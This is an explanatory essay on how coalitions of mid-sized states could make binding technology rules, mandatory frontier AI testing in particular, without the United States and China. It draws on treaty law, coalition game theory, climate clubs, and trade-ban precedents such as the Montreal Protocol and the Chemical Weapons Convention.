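# How coalitions of mid-sized states create binding technology standards without the leading producers

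## What does it mean to make a binding technology standard without the leading producers?

A binding technology standard is a rule, which states have a legal duty to follow, about how a technology must work or how companies must test it before they sell it. States usually make such rules by treaty. They usually want the countries that produce the technology to take part, because those countries have direct authority over the laboratories and factories involved. When the producing countries refuse, the other states can wait, or they can write the rule among themselves and look for ways to get the absent countries' companies to follow it.

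Artificial intelligence is a current example. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. They asked for mandatory pre-release testing of frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A day later, neither the United States nor China had signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Companies in those two countries build most of the strongest models.

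If the signatories turned their call into a treaty, a Norwegian inspector would still have no right to enter a data centre in Texas, and a Canadian court could not make a laboratory in Hangzhou hold back a release. A state can tax a foreign company's sales on its territory and require a licence for them, but it can't control the building of the model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that each state in this position has to govern models from companies "it cannot license or tax".

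These states also cannot count on Washington to impose the test for them. By October 2026, the White House and some of the leading companies had released a joint commitment on frontier AI, but *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary document that points toward self-regulation.

### Which states count as mid-sized

A *leading producer* is a state whose firms make most of a technology or its most advanced versions. A *mid-sized state* has real economic or diplomatic weight but does not lead production of that technology. The same country can therefore be a leading producer of chipmaking machinery and a mid-sized state in AI. In AI, every state with such weight is mid-sized except the United States and China.

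Most of the literature uses the term "middle power", which has no settled definition. Scholars of international relations variously define it by military and material strength, regional influence, behaviour in international institutions, or what a state calls itself. Some writers on AI use it for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that defining the term by wealth leaves out states whose rule-making matters, such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers, and Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several G7 members. They instead define a middle power as a state that has no frontier developer at home but whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate.

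The test is whether, on outside estimates, any developer headquartered in the country had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations by 30 July 2026. The threshold comes from a Californian law. France and Canada are the borderline cases, because France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere train their own models, but below that threshold. Computing effort is only a stand-in for capability, and one large training run in Paris could move France out of the group.

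Other definitions use different criteria. In *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), the London think tank Chatham House includes countries that cannot compete with the two leaders but still aim to influence how AI develops. Emerson (2026), in *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*, considers lists based on existing groups, such as the OECD or the G20 without the United States. Limiting the OECD list to members with at least 20 million people leaves 14 countries. That threshold would exclude Norway and Finland, whose leaders head the list of signatories to the September call, so population seems a poor guide to which countries will do the work.

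Two members of any plausible coalition, the European Union and Taiwan, do not fit the word "state" well. The EU is a union of states, and Emerson thinks "middle power" understates its potential, because a united EU could be a leading global power. It still counts as mid-sized for AI because it has no frontier developer by the 10²⁶ test. Taiwan has a very large semiconductor industry and makes and enforces its own AI rules, but most governments do not recognise it as a state, which complicates its place in any treaty.

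### Rules by one state, by some, and by all

In unilateral rule-making, one country's legislature acts alone, as South Korea's did when it passed its AI Framework Act. This is relatively quick, but a company that dislikes the rule can stay out of that country's market without losing much.

Universal rule-making seeks agreement among all states, and the resulting agreements tend to have less substance. After a summit in New Delhi, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a statement in favour of safe and trustworthy AI. It contains no binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) says that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis.

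A *plurilateral agreement* lies in between. A group of states makes it among themselves and may or may not let others join. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) shows why this is attractive. It assumes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that middle powers can keep some freedom of choice by working together.

An international agreement can survive the departure of its largest member. The United States helped to found the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, and withdrew during Donald Trump's first term. As Emerson recounts, no other state left, and the renamed agreement now has 12 members. The comparison with AI is limited, because those countries gain from trading with one another even without the United States, while a coalition's rule for testing AI models that none of its members build achieves little until outside developers obey it.

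*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a serious case for starting with the leading producers instead. It proposes a treaty led by the United States and China, on the ground that any AI agreement depends on those two above all. How much this weakens the case for a coalition of mid-sized states depends on the purpose of the rule. A worldwide ban on building a certain kind of system fails if even one large state refuses to join. But a requirement to test models before selling them can do some good without every large state, at least in the markets it covers.

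### From a technical standard to an enforceable rule

People use "standard" to mean either a technical document or a legal duty. A technical standard specifies things like how to run a safety test, how to count computing operations, or what to include in the report, but it doesn't by itself require anyone to follow it. A legal rule creates that duty, and it often uses a technical measure to determine who must comply.

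Differences in that measure can change which models a rule covers. Schwab and colleagues compare the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, with South Korea's decree, which sets the figure at 10²⁶ and adds two further conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would presumptively fall into the EU's stricter class but outside South Korea's.

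A *binding rule* is one that states are legally obliged to follow once it is in force for them. Declarations and pledges are not binding, however firmly worded. In November 2026, nine heads of state and government and the chief executives of nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published. They committed themselves to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards, but took on no treaty obligation. The signatories included Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not the US government.

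A treaty text becomes binding in several steps, most of which follow the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Suppose Norway's prime minister signs a testing treaty that needs ten ratifications to take effect. Unless the negotiators agreed that signature alone would bind, Norway's only duty so far, under Article 18, is not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. Next, parliament approves the treaty and the government *ratifies* it, which formally tells other states that Norway consents to be bound.

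If Norway is the ninth state to ratify, the testing duty does not yet apply. The treaty *enters into force* when it meets its own conditions, in this case the tenth ratification. If negotiators set no condition, Article 24 requires every negotiating state to consent, so any one of them can block the treaty. Coalitions therefore have good reason to set an *entry-into-force threshold*, the number or combined weight of states that must join before the treaty binds any of them. Once the treaty is in force for Norway, Norway is a *party*. If a party later leaves and only nine remain, the treaty does not lapse for that reason alone, unless its text provides otherwise (Article 55).

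Even then, no company has to test anything, because the treaty binds Norway, not companies. Norway must pass a law, give a regulator the power to inspect and fine, and pay for the staff. Under Article 27, it cannot use its domestic law to excuse a failure to comply. Putting the treaty into domestic law is easy to neglect, and only 22 percent of the existing AI governance provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are in binding law.

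### Why outsiders have to find compliance worthwhile

A *non-party*, or "third state", is a state that has not accepted a treaty's obligations. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent, and Article 35 requires that consent to be express and in writing. A coalition therefore cannot impose a treaty obligation on the United States without its consent, however many states join.

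Article 38 allows one exception, since a treaty rule can bind outsiders if it becomes customary law, which consists of rules that states generally follow because they regard them as law. A rule that both leading producers reject is unlikely to become customary law. The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but never ratified it. LegaCarta's entry *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* notes that the Convention arguably binds all states anyway, because it largely wrote down customs that already existed.

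Article 34 protects states from obligations they have not accepted. It gives their companies no right to sell abroad on their own terms. A coalition that cannot command outsiders can still change what they find profitable, and the arithmetic can be quite simple. Imagine a developer that earns $2 billion a year in profit from the coalition's countries, and a test that costs it $100 million a year, including the delay. It will probably test. If a single country worth $50 million in profit makes the same demand, the developer does better to leave. (These figures are invented, and they ignore pressure from the developer's own government, which may not want it to comply.)

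Three means of shifting that calculation recur in treaties:

- Parties can restrict trade with states that have not accepted the rules, which is a *non-party trade measure*.
- They can set a *market-access condition*, a requirement that a product or service must meet before anyone may sell it in their territory, wherever it was made.
- They can join agreements together, so that a state which breaks or refuses one loses benefits under another; these are *linked agreements*.

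Control over essential inputs is a possible fourth. A stage of a supply chain is a *chokepoint* when it has so few suppliers that a buyer who loses them cannot soon find a replacement. The states that host those suppliers can threaten to withhold the goods. This is also a trade restriction, but it can hinder production as well as sales, so it could affect an AI model that no coalition country buys. How much of this power mid-sized states have in AI is uncertain. Chatham House finds them severely constrained on nearly every important input, including chips, but allows that some control and leverage are possible.

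### How companies make and sell a frontier model

Where a rule can take effect depends on how the product is made. A frontier model begins with *compute*, the processing power of specialised chips that developers own or rent in large data centres. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute, data and skilled labour needed to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

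The model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. The strength of each connection between units is called a *weight*. During training, the network processes enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the network makes an error. After a very large number of adjustments, the developer has a file of numbers that can write code or answer questions. Further training, known as post-training, refines the model's abilities and behaviour. Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from using extra compute when the model is used, so developers need chips to answer customers as well as to build the model.

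Many AI companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. This lets them watch for misuse, change the safeguards overnight or cut off a whole country. A regulator in a country where a company sells access can target the seller, the contract and the payments. It has much less to target if the developer uses a model only internally.

Other companies publish the weights for anyone to download. People with suitable hardware can then run and alter the model without being monitored, and the developer cannot recall it. Safeguards are also easier to remove from such models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that developers cannot revise their training and design choices after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace as they spread. Any test of these models therefore has to come before the weights are first published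 anywhere in the world. A company that first publishes in a non-party state and gives the weights away may have few sales in the coalition's countries to lose.

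## Why would states join before the leading producers do?

A country that adopts a costly safety rule bears the whole cost, but other countries get part of the benefit. If Norway makes companies test a technology that could cause accidents across borders, Sweden becomes a little safer whether or not it adopts the same rule. Sweden therefore has a reason to leave the testing to Norway. Economists call this *free-riding*, and it may keep a coalition of willing states small regardless of what the leading producers do.

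Most of the theory comes from climate economics, where free-riding is especially severe. In the basic model in Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015), a country that considers only its own interest sets a carbon price equal to its share of the world economy times the worldwide damage from a ton of emissions. If the world consisted of ten equal countries, each would act on a tenth of the damage, and together they would cut emissions by a tenth of the efficient amount. With countries of their actual sizes, the cut would be about 12 per cent of the efficient amount.

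States have an incentive to leave a technology rule to others only to the extent that its benefits cross borders. If a test's benefits to a country's own consumers outweigh the burden it imposes, the country can adopt it alone. Rules against dangers that can start anywhere and spread are harder to establish, because each state would rather the others took on the burden.

### Agreements that nobody can enforce from outside

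*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between sovereign states and that members can withdraw. A treaty that lasts must therefore be *self-enforcing*, meaning that no state would gain by joining or leaving.

Economists usually split this into two conditions, which they took from a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels. A coalition has *internal stability* if no member gains by leaving, and *external stability* if no outsider gains by joining. Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane*, write these as inequalities. If M(k) is what each member gets when there are k members, and O(k) is what each outsider gets, then a coalition of k is stable when

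- M(k) ≥ O(k − 1), so that leaving does not pay, and
- O(k) > M(k + 1), so that joining does not pay.

An example with invented numbers shows how restrictive these conditions are. It follows Barrett's logic but simplifies his equations. Ten identical states consider a treaty on testing a dangerous technology. Each state that carries out the treaty gives all ten, including itself, a benefit of 1, and gives up 3.5 to do so. If k members carry it out, each member gets k − 3.5 and each outsider gets k.

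If all ten take part, each gets 6.5. But a state acting alone gives up 3.5 to gain 1, so without a treaty no state acts and each gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's pursuit of self-interest leads to a result that is bad for all of them (Barrett 1999).

*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) describes the standard set-up for modelling a coalition of states, in which the members decide together, as if they were one player, and each outsider decides for itself. Three members would get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 each from testing, so they would agree not to test. Four would get 0.5 each, so they would test. If one of the four left, the other three would stop testing and the state that left would drop from 0.5 to 0, so no member has a reason to leave. An outsider gets 4 without testing and would get only 1.5 as the fifth member, so it has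 no reason to join.

A coalition of five falls apart because any member can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 4 by leaving, knowing that the other four will carry on. Members of larger coalitions, up to all ten states, also gain by leaving, and a coalition of three would gain a fourth member, so only a coalition of four is stable. Its members get 0.5 each and the six outsiders get 4 each, while all ten would get 6.5 each if they all joined.

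The four stay together because the treaty would collapse if any of them left. Ten states could try to copy this by threatening to abandon the treaty if anyone defects, but the threat isn't believable. If one state left, the other nine would still get 5.5 each, and they would have to give that up to punish it. Barrett's second model addresses this problem by having states meet repeatedly and letting them renegotiate after a defection. Barrett concludes from both models that when many countries share the resource, agreements can achieve little more than the countries would without cooperating.

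Other models give similar numbers. In the simplest model of climate agreements, stable coalitions have two or three members, however many countries there are. Nordhaus calls this the "small coalition paradox." He explains that each new member gives the group a reason to cut emissions further, so the required cuts move further from what any member would make alone, and leaving becomes more tempting.

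### What a penalty changes

Suppose each member also imposes a loss of 0.5 on each outsider, perhaps through a tariff. Joining gives a state a benefit of 1, costs it 3.5, and spares it a loss of 0.5 for every existing member. The state therefore gains by joining once there are more than (3.5 − 1)/0.5 = 5 existing members.

| Members already in | State joins and gets | Stays out, no penalty | Stays out, with penalty |
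|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 | 4.5 |

When the coalition has five members, a state outside it is indifferent to joining, but once there are six, it prefers to join. Each new member raises the penalty for the states still outside, so the rest follow until all ten have joined and no state is left to penalize.

A coalition of four is still stable, though, because a fifth state would get 1.5 by joining and 2 by staying out. The penalty makes a coalition of ten possible, but it is unclear how membership would grow from four to six, since the fifth state to join is worse off if no sixth joins.

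An entry-into-force threshold of six solves this, provided that the penalties also take effect only at the sixth ratification. If four or fewer other states ratify, the treaty stays dormant and a state loses nothing by ratifying. If exactly five others ratify, its ratification brings the treaty into force and raises its payoff from 0 to 2.5. If six or more others ratify, the table shows that joining is better than staying out. Ratifying therefore never leaves a state worse off than holding back. In practice, ratifying even a dormant treaty takes some political effort, so states may still wait for each other, but no state has to follow the rule until six have ratified.

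If only four states had to join, the treaty could take effect at a size where no fifth state wants to join. Requiring all ten states to join would let any one of them block the treaty, including a state that hoped it would fail.

Barrett combined the two devices in a 1997 paper, *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*. Hagen and Schneider summarise it as showing that a ban on trade with outsiders, together with a minimum participation clause, may help to sustain full cooperation. Barrett's model also treats all countries as identical, which is a serious limitation for a question about a state that differs from all the others.

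### A leading producer has more to lose

Suppose one of the ten states is the leading producer and has a cost of 10 instead of 3.5, because its companies make the technology and the rule interferes with far more of their business. It gains by joining only if more than (10 − 1)/0.5 = 18 other states are members, and there are only nine. Even with all nine inside, the producer gets 4.5 by staying out and 0 by joining, so it stays out.

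The other nine states can still go ahead. Their calculations have not changed, so a threshold of six still works, and each ends up with 5.5. They can join before the leading producer does partly because they have less to lose. But the example probably understates how much the producer's absence would matter, because in it the producer's participation is worth no more than any other state's.

To bring the producer in, the total penalty has to exceed its net cost of joining, which is 9. Each of the nine members would have to impose a loss of more than 1, over twice the original penalty. Alternatively, they could soften the rule until it cost the producer less than 5.5. A penalty that works well on other mid-sized states may thus have no effect on the state whose conduct matters most, because its effect depends on how large the penalty is relative to that state's stake.

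Bourany (2024) finds something similar in a model of climate agreements. The best club includes every country except several fossil-fuel producers (Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran), even though members put a 50 per cent tariff on non-members' goods. Attracting more countries would mean lowering the carbon tax for everyone, and past a certain point the harm from a lower tax outweighs the benefit of extra members. The club's tax of $110 a ton is already below the $130 that would be best if nobody could free-ride.

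### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus's climate club is the best-known attempt to quantify such penalties. Members agree on a minimum domestic carbon price, say $25 a ton, which they can reach through a tax or tradable permits. They also put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to make countries join, so it need not depend on the carbon emitted in making each product. A duty based on that carbon would miss many emissions. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so such a duty would barely affect emissions from its coal-fired power stations.

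Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and used estimates of trade, emissions and the cost of cutting emissions. He then tried 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent, and searched each for a coalition that no group of regions would want to leave or join.

Without a tariff on non-members, no region joined at any target carbon price. At targets of $12.50 and $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2 per cent or more was enough for every region to join. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff captured over 90 per cent of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring every region in, and at mid-range tariffs the world's average carbon price was lower than with a $50 target, because so many regions chose to face the tariff rather than join. A stricter rule raises the cost of joining while the cost of the tariff stays the same. The ten-state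 producer has the same problem, but here the strictness of the rule causes it.

Nordhaus estimates what the United States would gain or lose by joining a club of the other high-income countries with a $25 carbon price. Without penalties, it is $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With a 4 per cent tariff on non-members, staying out costs it $15.6 billion in trade losses, while joining brings it $36.7 billion because it can levy the tariff on countries still outside. Overall, it is $44.1 billion better off joining. Much of that gain comes at the expense of those countries and would shrink as they joined too. But the trade losses alone are nearly twice what the United States gains by free-riding.

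As a check, Nordhaus also started the model from the membership of the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that had no such tariff, and the coalition collapsed every time. He describes the club as an extended example, not a specific treaty proposal, and warns that tying climate policy to trade could damage an open trading system that took decades to build. He says there are no clear answers about how a club would begin, whether at a grand conference or with a few countries that invite the rest.

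### If the outsiders hit back

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. His proposal includes amendments to trade law that would allow the club's tariff and forbid countermeasures. The assumption is a strong one, because the amendments would not bind a state that has refused to join.

In the ten-state example, suppose every outsider retaliates by imposing a loss of 0.5 on every member. A state that joins then escapes the members' penalties but faces penalties from the remaining outsiders. This raises the tipping point from six members to eight. Smaller coalitions fare much worse. With four members and six outsiders, each member would lose 3 to retaliation over a treaty that had been worth 0.5 to it.

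Hagen and Schneider showed that if N states are identical and outsiders retaliate against a coalition's tariffs at the same rate, the tariffs weaken coalitions smaller than (N + 1)/2 and strengthen larger ones. They then ran a detailed trade model with Nordhaus's 15 regions. Full cooperation was still possible if tariffs were high enough, but with retaliation the outcome in which nobody cooperates was always stable too. The coalition had to cover well over half of world output before sanctions helped it grow. In most of their scenarios, sanctions would have broken up a coalition that was stable without them. They later published *Small climate clubs should not use trade sanctions* (2022).

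This is discouraging for a coalition without the leading AI producers. On the 2011 figures in Hagen and Schneider's model, the United States and China together had 32 per cent of world output. That left 68 per cent for the rest of the world, so nearly every other country would have to join before a general tariff became useful, and China's share has grown since then. *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, also by Hagen and Schneider, calls both Europe and the United States indispensable to a climate club that uses sanctions. Hagen and Schneider also cite a 2017 study by Christoph Böhringer and Thomas Rutherford, who found that even a trade war was not a credible threat for bringing the United States back into the Paris climate agreement, because the country had too much power in world markets. A technology rule need not have the same threshold as a carbon price, but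 the US market is equally large in either case.

*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) reaches a much more hopeful result with retaliation included. In its model, a core group of countries moves first. The core and everyone who joins it impose the trade taxes on outsiders that most benefit members, and outsiders retaliate in their own best interest. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour then look for the highest carbon price at which every country still joins.

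With the European Union as the only core member, that price is $36 a ton, and world emissions fall by 13.4 per cent. If the United States is also in the core, the price is $53 and emissions fall by 18.6 per cent. If China joins the core as well, the price is $89 and emissions fall by 28 per cent, compared with 41 per cent under ideal carbon pricing everywhere. So a core without the United States or China can still get both to join, provided that it requires a lower carbon price.

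Countries join this club in rounds, much as in the ten-state example. When the European Union and the United States form the core, Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Turkey are among the first to follow, because they trade heavily with one or both. Once they join, the next group has more to lose by staying out. Japan, Mexico and Saudi Arabia join in the fourth round, China in the fifth, and India and Australia last.

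The two models probably disagree about whether the European Union can start alone partly because their penalties differ in size. Hagen and Schneider tested tariffs of up to 10 per cent, whereas the border taxes that Farrokhi and Lashkaripour calculate have a median of about 17 per cent. Commitment also seems to matter. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour assume that core members stick to the rules, and check only at the end that they are better off than before. In Hagen and Schneider's model, any member can leave as soon as retaliation hurts. A real coalition would fall somewhere between the two, and could move closer to Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's more hopeful case by making early withdrawal difficult.

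### Penalties that hurt the states imposing them

A threat works only if the target expects the coalition to carry it out. Nordhaus's tariff is credible in theory because a large importer can gain from a small tariff. Foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers, so the importing country pays less for the goods before tax. In his model, the members would impose the tariff willingly. He contrasts this with European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which are likely to raise energy prices in Europe too.

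Most sanctions resemble the Russian case more than the tariff. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) includes a version in which members bear half of the losses they impose on outsiders. The sanctions then do less to enlarge the coalition, and emissions rise. In the ten-state example (without retaliation), the same assumption moves the tipping point from six members to seven. The problem would be worse for a state that refused to buy a technology it could not get elsewhere, because its own companies and public services would go without it.

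Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a penalty has to be severe to be effective, but that more severe penalties are usually less credible. He also warns that if outsiders think a treaty is unfair, blunt trade restrictions may only provoke them into a trade war. The restrictions must also apply to members that break the rules, or a state could escape them by joining and then doing nothing. But members who fear the penalty may weaken the rule to make sure they never incur it.

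Barrett thinks penalties can be credible. He argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat to ban trade in ozone-depleting chemicals was credible because carrying it out would also have served members' own interests by limiting leakage, the movement of production to countries outside the treaty. For climate policy, he advised writing separate agreements for industries such as aluminium and steel, where producers inside the treaty would not want competitors outside it to undercut them.

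An embargo on outsiders can also fail to make them join. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders*, modelled two groups of countries with different fuel demand and different exposure to environmental damage. Depending on how much the groups differed, an embargo could bring every country in, or be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. Results from models with identical countries may therefore not hold for a coalition of mid-sized states facing one or two very large producers.

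### Standards that spread without penalties

Some standards become more valuable to each user as others adopt them, which economists call a *network effect*. Barrett describes a choice between a cheap existing technology and a cleaner one that costs more. A country that switches alone pays the higher price and finds few places abroad to refuel or repair its machines, so no country wants to be first. Once enough countries have switched, the old technology becomes the inconvenient one, and the rest may follow even though they could still benefit from the cleaner air without switching.

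Barrett's example of a standard that has changed in this way is the one for oil tankers, which first had to have separate tanks for oil and ballast water, and later double hulls. A ship makes money by calling at many ports, so each country that turns away ships of the old design makes them less useful everywhere. Barrett suggested that the members of the International Maritime Organisation, the UN body for shipping, could do the same for hydrogen-powered container ships. Governments would ban large ships that used other fuels, and each ban would give the remaining governments more reason to join.

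The arithmetic is the same as for a penalty. Suppose members of the ten-state treaty impose no losses on outsiders, but each new member gains 0.5 for every state already using the standard. Joining is worthwhile once there are more than five members. The tipping point is therefore six, as before, and a threshold of six again solves the problem of who goes first. Outsiders have much less cause to retaliate, because nobody has set out to harm them. But the producer with a cost of 10 still stays out unless the shared standard is worth more to it than to the others.

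A common safety test for AI models could give states some incentive to join early. If every member accepted the result of one test, developers would save the cost of taking a different test in each country, and the saving would grow with each new member. A duty to hold back models that fail the test creates the opposite incentive, because a state that lets its developers release them anyway gains a commercial advantage, which grows as more states hold theirs back.

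## How do trade restrictions on non-members work, and are they lawful?

Barrett's example of a credible threat was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The original text covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Developed countries had to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by 1998. Developing countries got ten more years.

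A cut like that encourages leakage. A company could move its factory to a country outside the treaty and ship back the chemicals, or refrigerators containing them. Article 4 of the Protocol was meant to prevent both.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans

UNEP's *Article 4* gives the original wording, which set parties three tasks:

1. Within a year of the treaty's entry into force, they had to ban imports of the chemicals themselves from non-parties.
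2. Within three years, they had to list products containing the chemicals, and then ban imports of those products from non-parties.
3. Within five years, they had to decide whether they could feasibly restrict products made *with* the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards that a factory had cleaned with CFCs.

Parties also had to discourage exports to non-parties of the technology for making the chemicals, and to stop subsidising such exports. A later amendment required all parties to stop exporting the chemicals to non-parties.

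The import ban began in January 1990, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). The product list took effect in May 1992 and covered six categories, including refrigerators, vehicle air conditioners and fire extinguishers. Parties never carried out the third step. In 1993 their technical advisers reported that CFC solvents left no detectable trace on electronics, and that testing other goods for tiny residues would cost far more than it was worth. A coalition restricting goods designed with an untested AI model would have a similar problem, because a finished design or program carries no reliable sign of which model helped make it.

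The treaty's accounting rules put pressure on exporters too. A country's "consumption" was its production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 countries could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. If a country made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-party, its consumption was now 100 tonnes instead of 80, so the exports counted against its own allowance. Exporters therefore had a reason to persuade their customers' governments to join.

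Under paragraph 8, parties could trade with a non-party despite the bans if their meeting found that the state complied fully with the controls and had supplied data to prove it. The restrictions therefore depended on what a state did about the chemicals, and only indirectly on whether it had joined.

Article 16 required eleven ratifications for entry into force, from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. Without the United States, the second condition would have been much harder to meet than the first. The OECD lists 1986 consumption for 19 countries and the European Community. The United States had about 32 per cent of that total and the Community about 30 per cent. If the United States had stayed out, nearly every other country on the list would have had to ratify.

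The first 46 countries to ratify the Montreal Protocol included all the major producers of CFCs, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. The United States had banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978 and later proposed international controls, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. DuPont, the main American producer, announced in 1986 that substitutes could be on sale within five years, given the right incentives. The protocol is therefore a precedent for leading producers using trade bans to bring in other countries, which is nearly the reverse of what a coalition of mid-sized states would attempt.

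### Did the bans make states join?

South Korea is the best evidence that the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions persuaded countries to join. Its CFC industry supplied 36 per cent of domestic consumption in 1989 and 52 per cent a year later, and the country could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected the cost of adapting to exceed any aid it would receive. But South Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European buyers. It joined in 1992. The threat to electronics came largely from the provision on goods made with CFCs. The parties abandoned that provision in 1993 without ever imposing it, but it may have been much of the reason South Korea joined.

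India and China are the best evidence for another explanation, that developing countries joined because they were offered financial help. The two countries had nearly 40 per cent of the world's people and made clear they would join only if richer countries helped to pay. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990, although Article 4's trade restrictions had been in the text since 1987. In 1990, at a meeting in London, the parties agreed to set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for 1991–93 and another $80 million if India and China joined. Membership then rose quickly.

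The OECD thinks the causes cannot be separated, but it suggests a plausible sequence. The fund brought in the two largest developing countries, which shrank the market outside the treaty. The trade bans then made it costly for almost any other country to stay out. As in the ten-state example, membership passed a tipping point, but here the parties paid some states to join. Substitutes were also cheaper and quicker to develop than industry had predicted, so joining cost less than governments had feared.

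The negotiators of Article 4 disagreed about its purpose. According to Brack's study of trade and the Protocol, some mainly wanted to maximise participation, while others mainly wanted to stop factories from moving and saw the extra members as a side effect. The bans and the other incentives seem to have kept factories from moving, since the OECD found very few documented cases of relocation. Smuggling was a bigger problem. It came to an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year by 1997, partly because owners of old air conditioners still wanted cheap CFCs.

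*Using trade provisions to make environmental agreements more dynamic* (Morin, Laurens and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from beyond this one treaty. It examines whether environmental treaties with trade provisions attract more members after they take effect. In the conference version, which covers 647 treaties, each additional provision restricting trade is associated with roughly 15 per cent more accessions. Provisions that encourage trade show no such pattern. The link between restrictions and accessions weakens, but doesn't disappear, after controlling for the original members' total population. This correlation doesn't establish causation, because states may put trade restrictions in the treaties they care about most, and those treaties might have grown anyway. The paper also acknowledges a 2003 study that disputes whether the trade provisions made the Montreal Protocol more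 attractive to join.

### Chemical weapons and the American Senate

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, is a closer precedent in one respect because it could take effect without the United States.

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, and restricts trade less where the chemicals have more peaceful uses. Schedule 1 chemicals have few or no peaceful uses, and a party may send them only to another party, according to the WTO's *International export regulations and control*. A ban on transfers of Schedule 2 chemicals to and from non-parties began on 29 April 2000, after a three-year transition, according to the OPCW (2001), the organisation that administers the treaty. Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large quantities, may still go to non-parties, but the exporter needs a certificate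 from the receiving state that they will be used only for permitted purposes. In a later decision, the OPCW's member states credited such measures with promoting universal membership.

The Convention would enter into force 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, which fixed the date at 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States joined. If it did not, American chemical companies would face the restrictions on trade with non-members. The White House's *Industry, business support CWC* cited a Chemical Manufacturers Association estimate that $500–600 million a year in trade was at risk. A companion sheet, the White House's *Industry strongly supports CWC*, warned that penalties designed for "rogue states" would fall on American firms. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* records that the Senate approved the treaty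 by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, five days before it took effect.

The White House was campaigning for ratification, so it had a strong incentive to quote an alarming figure. The trade restrictions probably affected the timing of ratification and perhaps some votes, and they gained the support of an industry that might have resented inspections. But they did not have to win over a government that opposed the rule, because the United States had helped negotiate the Convention, had signed it in 1993, and already planned to destroy its own chemical weapons.

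### Hazardous waste and the American exception

The United States signed the Basel Convention, which controls international trade in hazardous waste, in 1990 but never ratified it, and so is not a party. Article 4(5) bars parties from exporting waste covered by the treaty to a non-party or importing it from one. In principle, this should have stopped the United States from trading such waste with most of the world.

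Article 11 softens the ban by allowing parties to trade waste with a non-party under a separate agreement, provided that the agreement's environmental standards are no weaker than the Convention's. The United States has such arrangements with Canada and Mexico, and with other members of the OECD for waste intended for recycling. These let American companies ship waste to many of the places they would choose anyway, so the ban gives the United States little reason to ratify.

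A series of bilateral deals could weaken an AI treaty with a similar clause in the same way. Each party would be tempted to make its own deal with the United States, especially if its companies depended on American models. The Montreal Protocol avoided this by having the parties decide together whether a non-member complied.

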